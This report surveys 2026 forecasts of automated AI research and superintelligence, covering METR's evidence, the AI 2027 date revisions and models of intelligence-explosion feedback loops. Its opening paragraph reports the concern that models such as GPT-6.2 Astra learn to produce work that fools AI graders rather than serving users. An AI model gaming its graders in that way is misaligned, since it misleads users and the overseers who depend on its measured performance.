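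The rejection rate could change. If companies train models to satisfy automatic graders, the models may learn to produce work that looks right to a grader but is less useful to people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This might distort OpenAI's own measure, because an AI classifies the outcomes, and a model that fooled it more often would seem to be improving at real work. OpenAI's interviewees, who see the work itself, still complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop".

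### Proofs of famous open problems

In the same month that OpenAI's agents failed to finish half of their three-hour tasks without help, AI solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for years. On October 6 OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs, which a computer can check line by line. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes one of these results, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which no human expert had managed to prove. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving a large class of problems believed to be intractable.

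Proving a stated theorem is an unusually well-specified task because the statement fixes the goal. The work requires no knowledge of a company's code or a colleague's preferences, and a proof checker can reject mistakes with little effort. A very low success rate is therefore acceptable. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 500 attempts would have a 99% chance of producing at least one proof, which the checker would identify. Real attempts at a hard theorem are not independent, so the true chance would be lower, but failed attempts still waste little except computing time. Someone who needs serving code can't use an agent with a 1% success rate, because a person would have to review hundreds of versions to find a good one.

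The mathematical results also differ from the internal records in how they treat failures. A list of solved problems leaves out those that the model tried and failed to solve, so it shows the best that AI can do. OpenAI's success rates show how AI does on average, because they include every failure that the classifier could identify.

Mathematics looks more like other work when people have to do the checking. The Rundown AI reports that on October 7, the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error undermined an argument and the results that depended on it. OpenAI revised fourteen others the same day. A proof checker would have rejected an argument with such an error.

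Mowshowitz describes a similar contrast within GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. It is therefore most useful when someone can arrange the work so that it doesn't need to. A forecast of automated AI research thus depends on how much of that research people can arrange in this way. A new training method is fairly easy to score by whether it lowers pretraining loss, though each trial uses expensive computing power. There is no automatic way to score decisions about which line of research deserves that computing power.

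OpenAI's staff credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they were asked about, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher expressed "no confidence" that their advantage over AI in generating ideas would last.

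## AI 2027 and its authors' changing dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the AI Futures Project's most famous publication. It tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that fully automates coding at the start of 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of that year. After publishing it in April 2025, the authors moved their forecasts to later years, but METR's report on Anthropic led them to return to 2027. They explained each revision publicly, so readers can check what changed their minds.

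### How the scenario reached 2027

AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its authors also built a model to forecast when coding would be automated. The model started from METR's time horizons and had two main steps.

The model first extended the horizon until it was long enough for an AI to do a top programmer's work. The authors allowed for both exponential growth and superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Eli Lifland, the forecaster who led this work, gave superexponential growth a 45% chance before counting any help from AI.

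Suppose the horizon starts at 15 minutes, the target is a working month of 167 hours, and the first doubling takes 7 months. The target is 9.4 doublings away. Exponential growth reaches it in 66 months and superexponential growth in 44.

The model then shortened this estimate to account for AI speeding up the research. If AI made research 1.5 times as fast over the second half of those 44 months of progress, that half would take 15 months instead of 22, and the total would fall to 37. The assumed speed-up grew as AI approached full automation of coding.

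In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues stressed that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think an event has a 50% chance of having happened. Someone who gives 2026 a 10% chance, 2027 25% and 2028 15%, and spreads the other half over later years, has a most likely year of 2027 but a median at the end of 2028. Forecasts of advanced AI often have this shape, because it can't arrive much earlier than next year but could arrive decades later.

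At the launch, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario as a story, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. The others had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which is a much weaker claim than many readers would take from the title.

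### The dispute over the curve

In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, which objected above all to the model's superexponential curve. *The practical value of flawed models*, whose author had experimented with the model's code and set the curve's probability to about zero, agreed that the curve lacked justification.

The superexponential curve is oddly insensitive to its starting point. If the horizon in the example above started at 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, making it 60 times shorter than METR measured, exponential growth would take another 41 months to reach the target, while the superexponential curve would take only another 12.

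Lifland had already released a revised model when the critique appeared. titotal thought the revision met some of the objections but that most still stood. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* thanked titotal for finding a few mistakes, rejected most of the criticisms, and denied that the mistakes made the model bad. It still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. Lifland first wrote that the critique would not move the team's overall median much, but later thought the resulting changes might.

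titotal has the better of the argument about this particular curve. The general case for an upward bend, that an AI able to do any task would have an infinite horizon, gives no reason to start the bend now or to shorten each doubling by exactly 10%. It doesn't follow that 2027 was a silly date, because the model could also reach early dates with a fast exponential.

### How the authors graded their predictions

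*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's first months with what had happened. It gave each quantity a pace, where 1 means as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Quantity | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
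| A company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon | central path of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times that pace |
| The same horizon | path in the published graph | 0.66 times that pace |

The time horizon forecast has two grades because the graph the authors originally shared contained an error that made it rise too steeply. The much-criticised part of the model did well when graded on the path they had meant to show. This only mildly supports a superexponential curve, because different curves stay close together for the first year or two.

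Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI automates coding 21 months after publication and reaches superintelligence after 33 months. At 65% of that pace, AI would automate coding after 32 months, in late 2027, and reach superintelligence after 51 months, in mid-2029. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the two dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

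The average depends on the choice of quantities and how to combine them. Averaging the individual predictions without first grouping them by category gave 75%, though the authors consider that a worse measure. By July, more data had raised their own figure to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70 to 90%.

AI was speeding up software research less than AI 2027 had predicted, and this speedup matters more to the forecast than a company's valuation. The authors had lowered their estimate of what the speedup was in early 2025, so their new estimate for the end of that year was about the same as their old one for the start of the scenario. They had therefore misjudged the starting point as well as later progress.

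### Later dates, then earlier ones

The table shows the two lead forecasters' medians. The milestones differ between rows, so the dates are not strictly comparable. An Automated Coder could replace a company's software engineers, and a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) could replace its researchers.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
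| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

The later dates of early 2026 came with a new model, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. The AI Futures Project attributed much of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Lifland's date moved less than the model's because he had never fully accepted the old model's forecasts. The old model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028 when his was 2030.

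Newspapers reported this as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained of substantial errors in such articles. Its forecasters had moved their dates back, but anyone who thought 2027 had been their median would have overestimated the delay.

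Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier. The project attributed the change to evidence that had come in since the new model. When a reader asked in the discussion under the update what would change the dates further, the reply named a clearly superexponential METR trend, but said that a solid trend in coding uplift would be a much better guide.

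### Replacing time horizons with uplift

In August, Lifland and colleagues conceded that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as an input. They didn't know which horizon an Automated Coder would need, and people disagreed so strongly about the curve that the same data could lead to vastly different dates. Critics including titotal had made a similar argument. Lifland's team kept the time horizon as one of three inputs and added revenue and coding uplift, to which they gave the most weight.

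Their simple version of the uplift method extrapolates U − 1, where U is the uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so U − 1 is the extra output:

U(t) − 1 = (U0 − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The extra output (uplift minus 1) then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

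This method has a clearer target than a time horizon, because an AI that can replace all of a company's programmers must be multiplying their output many times. Its weakness is that estimates of the starting value differ widely. METR's follow-up trial found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought selection effects had lowered these figures. Anthropic's staff survey gave 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.2 gives a date of May 2029, and 4 gives September 2027.

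The doubling time is no more certain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra output doubled every two months. Correcting for an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who had the impression that growth was slower. METR measures the quantity that the authors used before fairly well, but nobody knows what value it has to reach. They replaced it with uplift, which has a reasonably clear target but which nobody measures well.

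For the revenue method, the authors noted that the leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point increase on the ECI. They extrapolated that trend to the revenue they would expect of a company that had just built an Automated Coder.

All three inputs gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as some reason for more confidence. It is a weak reason, because one person chose the parameters for all three and the same model of computing power and research converted each into a date. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland, however, looked at the results of the simple uplift model before setting his parameters.

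The data were compatible with very different forecasts. Kokotajlo's median was 26 months earlier than Lifland's, though both used the same three methods. Kokotajlo's 80% range for an Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third author, had a median of January 2029. He thought the model's estimates were overconfident, so he lowered its chance of an Automated Coder by 2030 from 70% to 60%.

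### The November update

METR's report appeared less than three months later. Anthropic's pace had doubled, and perhaps 80% of the increase was due to AI. On that estimate, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times its earlier level, so AI was multiplying it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Taking 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives almost the same answer, 2^0.8 = 1.74.

METR's uncertainty about the overall acceleration affects the result much more than the choice of arithmetic does. METR would not have been surprised by an overall factor of 1.3 or 3. With the same 80% share, the AI-caused factors would be 1.2 and 2.1.

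Lifland and colleagues used an AI-caused factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's parameters, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They estimated that this factor also put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August they had judged progress to be slower than in the scenario, but that assessment averaged many quantities, while this comparison uses just one.

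They then estimated when SAR would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date of SAR | Main input |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 | METR's report |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 | recent pace of progress, parameters from the AI Futures Model |
| Uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 | ECI, with assumptions about past uplift |
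| Share of Anthropic's research that AI does | late 2027 | Anthropic's chart |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | some time in 2027 | assumption that better software alone can keep progress accelerating |
| Exponential growth in uplift | mid-2028 | self-reported uplift |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right lessons from them. The second method estimates when AI's research taste will reach the level required for SAR if it keeps improving at the recent rate. This method and the ones based on Anthropic's chart and on self-reported uplift all leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their three dates may be too late. But self-reports probably overstate uplift, which would make the mid-2028 date too early.

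The uplift-per-point method gives December 2027 if the self-reports are accurate. It gives July if AI provided no meaningful help a year ago and all of the speed-up came after that, which would make the recent growth steeper.

### Six methods, but few sources

Several of the six methods depend on the same evidence, so the agreement among their dates is weaker support than it appears. The research-taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model and shares its parameters. The model's February date depends directly on METR's figure of 1.7. The uplift extrapolation and one version of the uplift-per-point method both use self-reports, and METR had also seen Anthropic's staff polls, though it gave them little weight. Nearly all of the new evidence came from one company. If Anthropic's recent pace is temporary, or METR overestimated AI's share of it, several of the dates will be too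 early for the same reason.

The earliest date deserves the most caution. To get it, the authors kept only their model's simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In a typical run of this kind, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When the authors also required a factor of 1.2 in May, SAR arrived later, because the speedup grew more slowly between May and November than in most runs that matched only the November figure.

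Filtering in this way assumes that METR's estimate is correct. Suppose the model was right to give a factor of 1.7 or more a 4% chance, and that METR would report such a factor 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. After METR's report, the chance that it was true would be only 25%. If METR made false reports 1% of the time instead of 10%, the chance would be 77%. Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell which of these two error rates is closer to the real one.

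The surprise could also mean that the model was wrong. In that case, the 4% estimate was too low, and the surviving runs are not a reliable guide either. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no strong conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned of possible modelling errors but considered these very unlikely to overturn the main findings.

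The forecasters' final forecasts are judgments that draw on all these methods. Every forecaster thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028. For both forecasts, they assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI development much.

### Objections to the November dates

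Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think people were reading too much into them. One objection is that METR studied the automation of AI research, so its report contains no evidence on how quickly a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would produce an AI that beats experts in every other field (TED-AI). Progress in those fields might have to wait for data from outside AI research.

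This objection applies most strongly to the TED-AI forecast. If SAR arrives in the second half of 2027, TED-AI must follow within months to arrive before 2028. In February, Kokotajlo had expected about a year between the full automation of coding and superintelligence, and Lifland about two. The authors base the faster pace after SAR on their model. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's findings as moderate evidence that such a feedback loop would work.

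Tadepalli also doubts that AI's help explains most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, twice the usual experimental compute speeds up research by a factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37. Only two-thirds of progress comes from better methods, so overall progress speeds up by a factor of 1.24. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more compute, so Tadepalli expects the extra compute to matter about as much as AI's help. Some of that extra compute would be an indirect effect of AI. But a company can't keep doubling its compute as cheaply as it can copy software, so the source of the speed-up affects how long it can last.

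The size of the reported uplift is also disputed. Making each researcher seven times as fast would explain most of METR's estimate. On the assumptions Tadepalli uses, this is worth as much as having 49 times as many researchers, because extra people get in one another's way. Anthropic should then be willing to lose 98% of its researchers to keep its best AI. In OpenAI's survey, however, the median respondent would give up only 40% of the team. On the same assumptions, that implies that AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

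That comparison is useful but too harsh. OpenAI asked what its staff would give up to use the best AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model that was already helping them, so 1.3 excludes GPT-5.2's contribution. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift is probably higher, but not by much. Even so, the two companies' figures, 7 and 1.3, are so far apart that at least one must be a poor measure of AI's contribution to research at a leading lab.

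Google's latest models have caught up with the leaders on public tests, although Tadepalli had assumed that stronger internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. This is weak evidence against the idea that the lab with the most AI help pulls away from the rest, because Google may still be behind on unreleased models.

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November update but thinks it is too large. He puts SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He would still be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. He also thinks many people were making changes they should have made months earlier, given what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said.

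### Are the authors learning from the data?

A forecast can be good even if its date changes. A forecaster who expects to choose a later date next month should choose it now, so a good forecaster's changes are hard to predict. The authors have moved their dates both earlier and later, as they said they would. Every date Kokotajlo gave in 2026 for an Automated Coder lies inside the 80% range he published in August. On that evidence, his dates have moved about as much as his stated uncertainty would suggest.

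Lifland's change in November is harder to reconcile with his earlier forecast. In August he gave a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. By November he thought SAR, a more demanding milestone, was likely in 2027. His August range allowed for this, but it extended to 2070 and so ruled out very little.

His move also ended a disagreement that had lasted for years. In August a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not drawn closer even as the expected date approached. Lifland and his colleagues agreed that this was somewhat concerning, and one admitted to increasing angst about it. A year and a half of public benchmark results had not brought the two forecasts together. Three months later Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed on SAR in 2027, and they named METR's report, whose key evidence is secret, as the biggest single reason.

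Data on time horizons and revenue constrain parts of the forecast. Both can be compared with the scenario every few months, and both have roughly followed it. But the largest changes in the forecast dates, later in the December 2025 model and earlier in November 2026, came from new estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of it. There is no agreed way to measure this speedup, and plausible estimates range from small to transformative. Until someone measures it better, the dates can easily move by years again.

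The November forecast can soon be tested. In half of the runs that match METR's figure, SAR arrives by February 2027. If Anthropic still needs its human researchers that summer, the fastest runs will have been wrong, although the methods that gave late 2027 and mid-2028 could still be right. A deliberate slowdown would prevent a fair test, because the authors forecast only what happens without a slowdown.

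## Tom Davidson's account of how automated research could lead to superintelligence

Tom Davidson, who works at the research group Forethought, separates two conclusions that people drew from METR's report on Anthropic. The first is that AI will soon automate AI research, and the second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. He separates them because the first could be true without the second. An AI company could replace all its human researchers with AI in 2027 and still not have superintelligence in 2030. Automating the research would speed up progress, but progress would slow again if the difficulty of finding improvements then grew faster than the AI's ability to find them. Davidson moved strongly towards the first conclusion and moderately towards the second.

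Forecasters were already treating these as separate questions in 2025. In METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), 8 AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The median among 10 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of forecasting on general questions, was 8%. When METR asked them to suppose that AI was outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%. The experts put the chance of a threefold acceleration above 50% only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and some superforecasters doubted it even then. The sample was very small, and the forecasts were made before 2026.

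### Three links in a loop

Davidson describes a feedback loop in which better AI, as measured by the ECI, supplies more research labour. The added labour increases total research effort, which also depends on computing power, and more effort produces better AI.

Davidson now thinks that a given improvement in AI adds much more research labour than he used to believe. According to METR, Anthropic's effective research labour grew quickly while its models gained about two years' worth of benchmark progress. Davidson had expected that much extra labour to require a far larger gain. His revision depends on METR's guess that AI caused most of the speed-up.

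Davidson changed his mind only slightly about how far extra labour raises total effort. Anthropic's pace doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that more labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. But he finds a moderate view more plausible, on which computing power caps the speed-up at several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to test for a cap that high.

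He also thinks that a given amount of effort improves AI a bit more than he had assumed, because part of the speed-up in late 2025 seems to have come from progress being easier.

These revisions are connected, because anyone who doubts that AI supplied the extra labour still has to explain why progress doubled. They should probably conclude that effort yields more than expected, unless they can show that another input grew faster, such as hiring or computing power for experiments. Tadepalli suspects that computing power for experiments grew faster. If so, METR's report supports the whole loop less than Davidson thinks. Davidson himself concludes that the outcome is still uncertain.

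### When growth speeds up

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put the loop into an equation. Their 22 authors include Davidson and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Let A be the level of software, meaning how much a company gets out of a fixed amount of computing power, and E the research effort:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

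Here c is a constant, and λ sets how much extra effort raises the pace. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort gives only 1.5 times the pace, because researchers duplicate one another's work. β sets how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the pace by 24% unless effort rises.

Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. E then rises in step with A, and the equation becomes:

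growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up only if λ exceeds β. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, this factor is 2^(−0.2) = 0.87, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. Swapping the values gives 2^0.2 = 1.15, or about 15% more time per doubling. In the table, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is Chan and colleagues' figure for how long better software currently takes to double training efficiency.

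| λ | β | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 13% shorter | 26 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | the same | 45 months |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 15% longer | 91 months |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 24% shorter | 18 months |

The last row uses averages of estimates from three areas of AI research. From these averages, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as today's after about 17 months.

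Economists usually report the ratio r = λ/β, which must exceed 1 for growth to accelerate. The ratio alone does not determine how fast growth accelerates. It is 1.5 in the first row and 1.39 in the last, but growth accelerates faster in the last row because the difference between λ and β is larger.

Taken literally, the first row also makes A infinite after 35 months, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, and nobody knows how far away those limits are. So even if r is above 1 today, the acceleration might end before superintelligence.

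Even a loop that slows down could produce large software gains. If automation multiplied research effort by 100 and the swapped values applied, the pace would jump 6.3-fold and then decline, but software would improve 10,000-fold before the pace fell back to today's. That would take about two years, compared with five at today's pace. A hundredfold increase is small compared with Chan and colleagues' estimate of the possible workforce. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day, and AI agents have used about half a million tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-quality AI would need no more computing power to run than today's AI.

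### Estimates of the returns to research

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published values of r. They come from Daniel Eth and Davidson; Davidson and Tom Houlden; Ege Erdil and colleagues; and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
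| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | none given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. Computing power grew rapidly in the years that the estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from this growth, which would make the estimates of r too high for a loop with fixed computing power. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which is a rough proxy for the effort inside a secretive company.

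Tadepalli's more basic objection is that the equation treats twice as many researchers as twice the effort. By that logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow down the rest of the research, and if only capability improves, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks and gains no extra labour. In this model, an intelligence explosion needs a return above 1 on both capability and efficiency.

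Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency. This is the ratio of the logarithms of two growth rates, about 2.5-fold a year in what a unit of computing power can do and about 2.4-fold in research staff. The return for capability is 3.45, based on METR's time horizons. On Tadepalli's assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research that people still have to do. This assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, so the figure is probably too high if AI still can't do short tasks that require judgment.

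Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while knowing the exact growth rate of time horizons would remove almost none. METR's chart of time horizons, the best-known evidence in the debate over dates, therefore has very little bearing on this part of the debate.

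### Computing power for experiments

Chan and colleagues' equation and Tadepalli's model leave out the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked how far labour can replace this computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input makes up for a shortage of the other.

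If σ is above 1, clever planning can replace experiments, and the condition for acceleration is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is exactly 1, λ must first be multiplied by labour's share in research. With λ = 0.6 and a share of one half, the result is 0.3, which is below a β of 0.4, so the loop that sped up in the earlier example would slow down. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers there are. Progress can then keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

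The height of the ceiling matters a great deal, and it depends on σ. If labour and computing power have equal weight and computing power is fixed, unlimited labour could at most double research effort when σ = 0.5, but could raise it 16-fold when σ = 0.8. A company in the second case would also hit a bottleneck eventually, but by then it might have built something far beyond today's AI.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024 as wages and chip prices moved. They got two opposite answers:

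- Measured in raw computing power, σ was 2.58. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee, which suggests that the two are good substitutes.
- Measured in experiments near the size of the best current models, σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Such experiments became more expensive faster than wages did, because the models grew, and the companies still spent a rising share on computing. That suggests extra staff are of little use without more experiments.

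The data can't settle which is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used one-third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. They concede that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate, because it holds the number of large experiments constant.

A remaining practical question is how large an experiment has to be. Researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones, and Chan and colleagues think more research could improve those predictions. But some small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier. More efficient software doesn't remove this problem by itself, because it reduces the compute that experiments need but increases the effective scale of frontier models in the same proportion.

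### Methods that appear only at larger scale

Some improvements help large models much more than small ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is one example. If much of past progress came from such improvements, researchers found new methods partly because their computing power kept growing, and a large number of automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would run out of improvements to find.

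METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year, which partly answers the objection, but Davidson gives this only a little weight because METR wasn't confident. The objection is also weaker because companies are still adding chips. Assuming fixed computing power is a reasonable simplification for a loop that takes a few months but less so for one that takes two years, so the objection is most damaging to the fastest scenarios.

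Training time causes a similar difficulty. A large training run can take three months or more, but at ten times today's pace, a year of progress would have to fit into five weeks. Companies could get round this by repeatedly improving a model they had already trained, or by training more efficiently. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

### Can AI learn research judgment?

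A computer may not be able to check whether a research direction is good, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research is unusually checkable. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he addresses Toby Ord's point that AI can prove theorems but has shown little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, without that ability. He thinks the ability matters even less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mainly want a recipe that makes training cheaper or models smarter, whether or not anyone can explain it.

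*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses Cindy Wu's objection that somebody first has to choose what to measure. Wu thinks that turning a vague goal into a score that a model can't game is most of the work of building general AI. Patel proposes several scores, including loss on unseen text and how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game.

Loss is a weaker measure than Davidson suggests, because a company that optimised loss alone would have missed reasoning models. The video game test is closer to what people mean by intelligence, but it doesn't measure skill at choosing what to research.

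Patel argues more convincingly that improvements in one field spread to others. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, and they developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code. Both turned out to be useful for much else. In a comparison Patel commissioned of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better model designs did. Most of the gain came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without being experts in other subjects. This is some evidence against Tadepalli's worry that a superhuman AI researcher would have to wait for data from outside. The comparison covers only pretraining, however, and Chan and colleagues expect that fields such as biology may still depend on slow and costly feedback from the real world.

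### Who expects what, and when

In autumn 2026, several prominent people gave dates for different milestones. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his date in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). Erdil debated Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), and Ryan Greenblatt spoke to Patel in a separate interview. In *'It's Soon'*, Kanchwala reported the forecast of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg's estimate appeared on the news site Digg in November.

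| Forecaster | Date | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | about a 1 in 3 chance by November 2027, if development does not slow | AI much better than humans at almost everything |
| Mowshowitz | somewhat under 50% in 2027 | AI that can take over AI research |
| Legg | 65% before 2028 | "Minimal AGI", roughly ordinary human cognitive ability |
| Hassabis | 2028 or 2029 | artificial general intelligence (AGI), with the full range of human cognitive abilities |
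| Patel | by 2030, plausibly 2027 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field |
| Greenblatt | around 2033 | AI that beats all humans on the job |
| Erdil | about 20% before 2029 | an intelligence explosion leading to AI more competent than any human expert |
| Erdil | 2040 (median) | full automation |

Christiano accepts the whole loop and the step beyond it. He argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could gain abilities that people would have very little chance of competing with. Mowshowitz also accepts the loop, so his doubt is mostly about when AI can take over the research. The two forecasts are compatible because the chance given for the later milestone, one-third, is lower than the chance given for the earlier one, a little under one half.

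Patel has changed his view the most. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he was "moderately bearish" about the short term and argued that training on checkable outcomes would be a dead end if AI were close to learning as people do. Earlier in 2026, he would still have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. The results in mathematics changed his mind. He still thinks current models are worse than people at almost everything, but he expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

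Greenblatt's median date for the full automation of AI research is 2030 or 2031, two or three years before his median date for AI that outperforms everyone on the job. Yet he expects the second milestone to follow the first within about a year. These forecasts are consistent because the last step may take very long in a minority of scenarios, which pushes back the median date for the second milestone without changing the typical gap.

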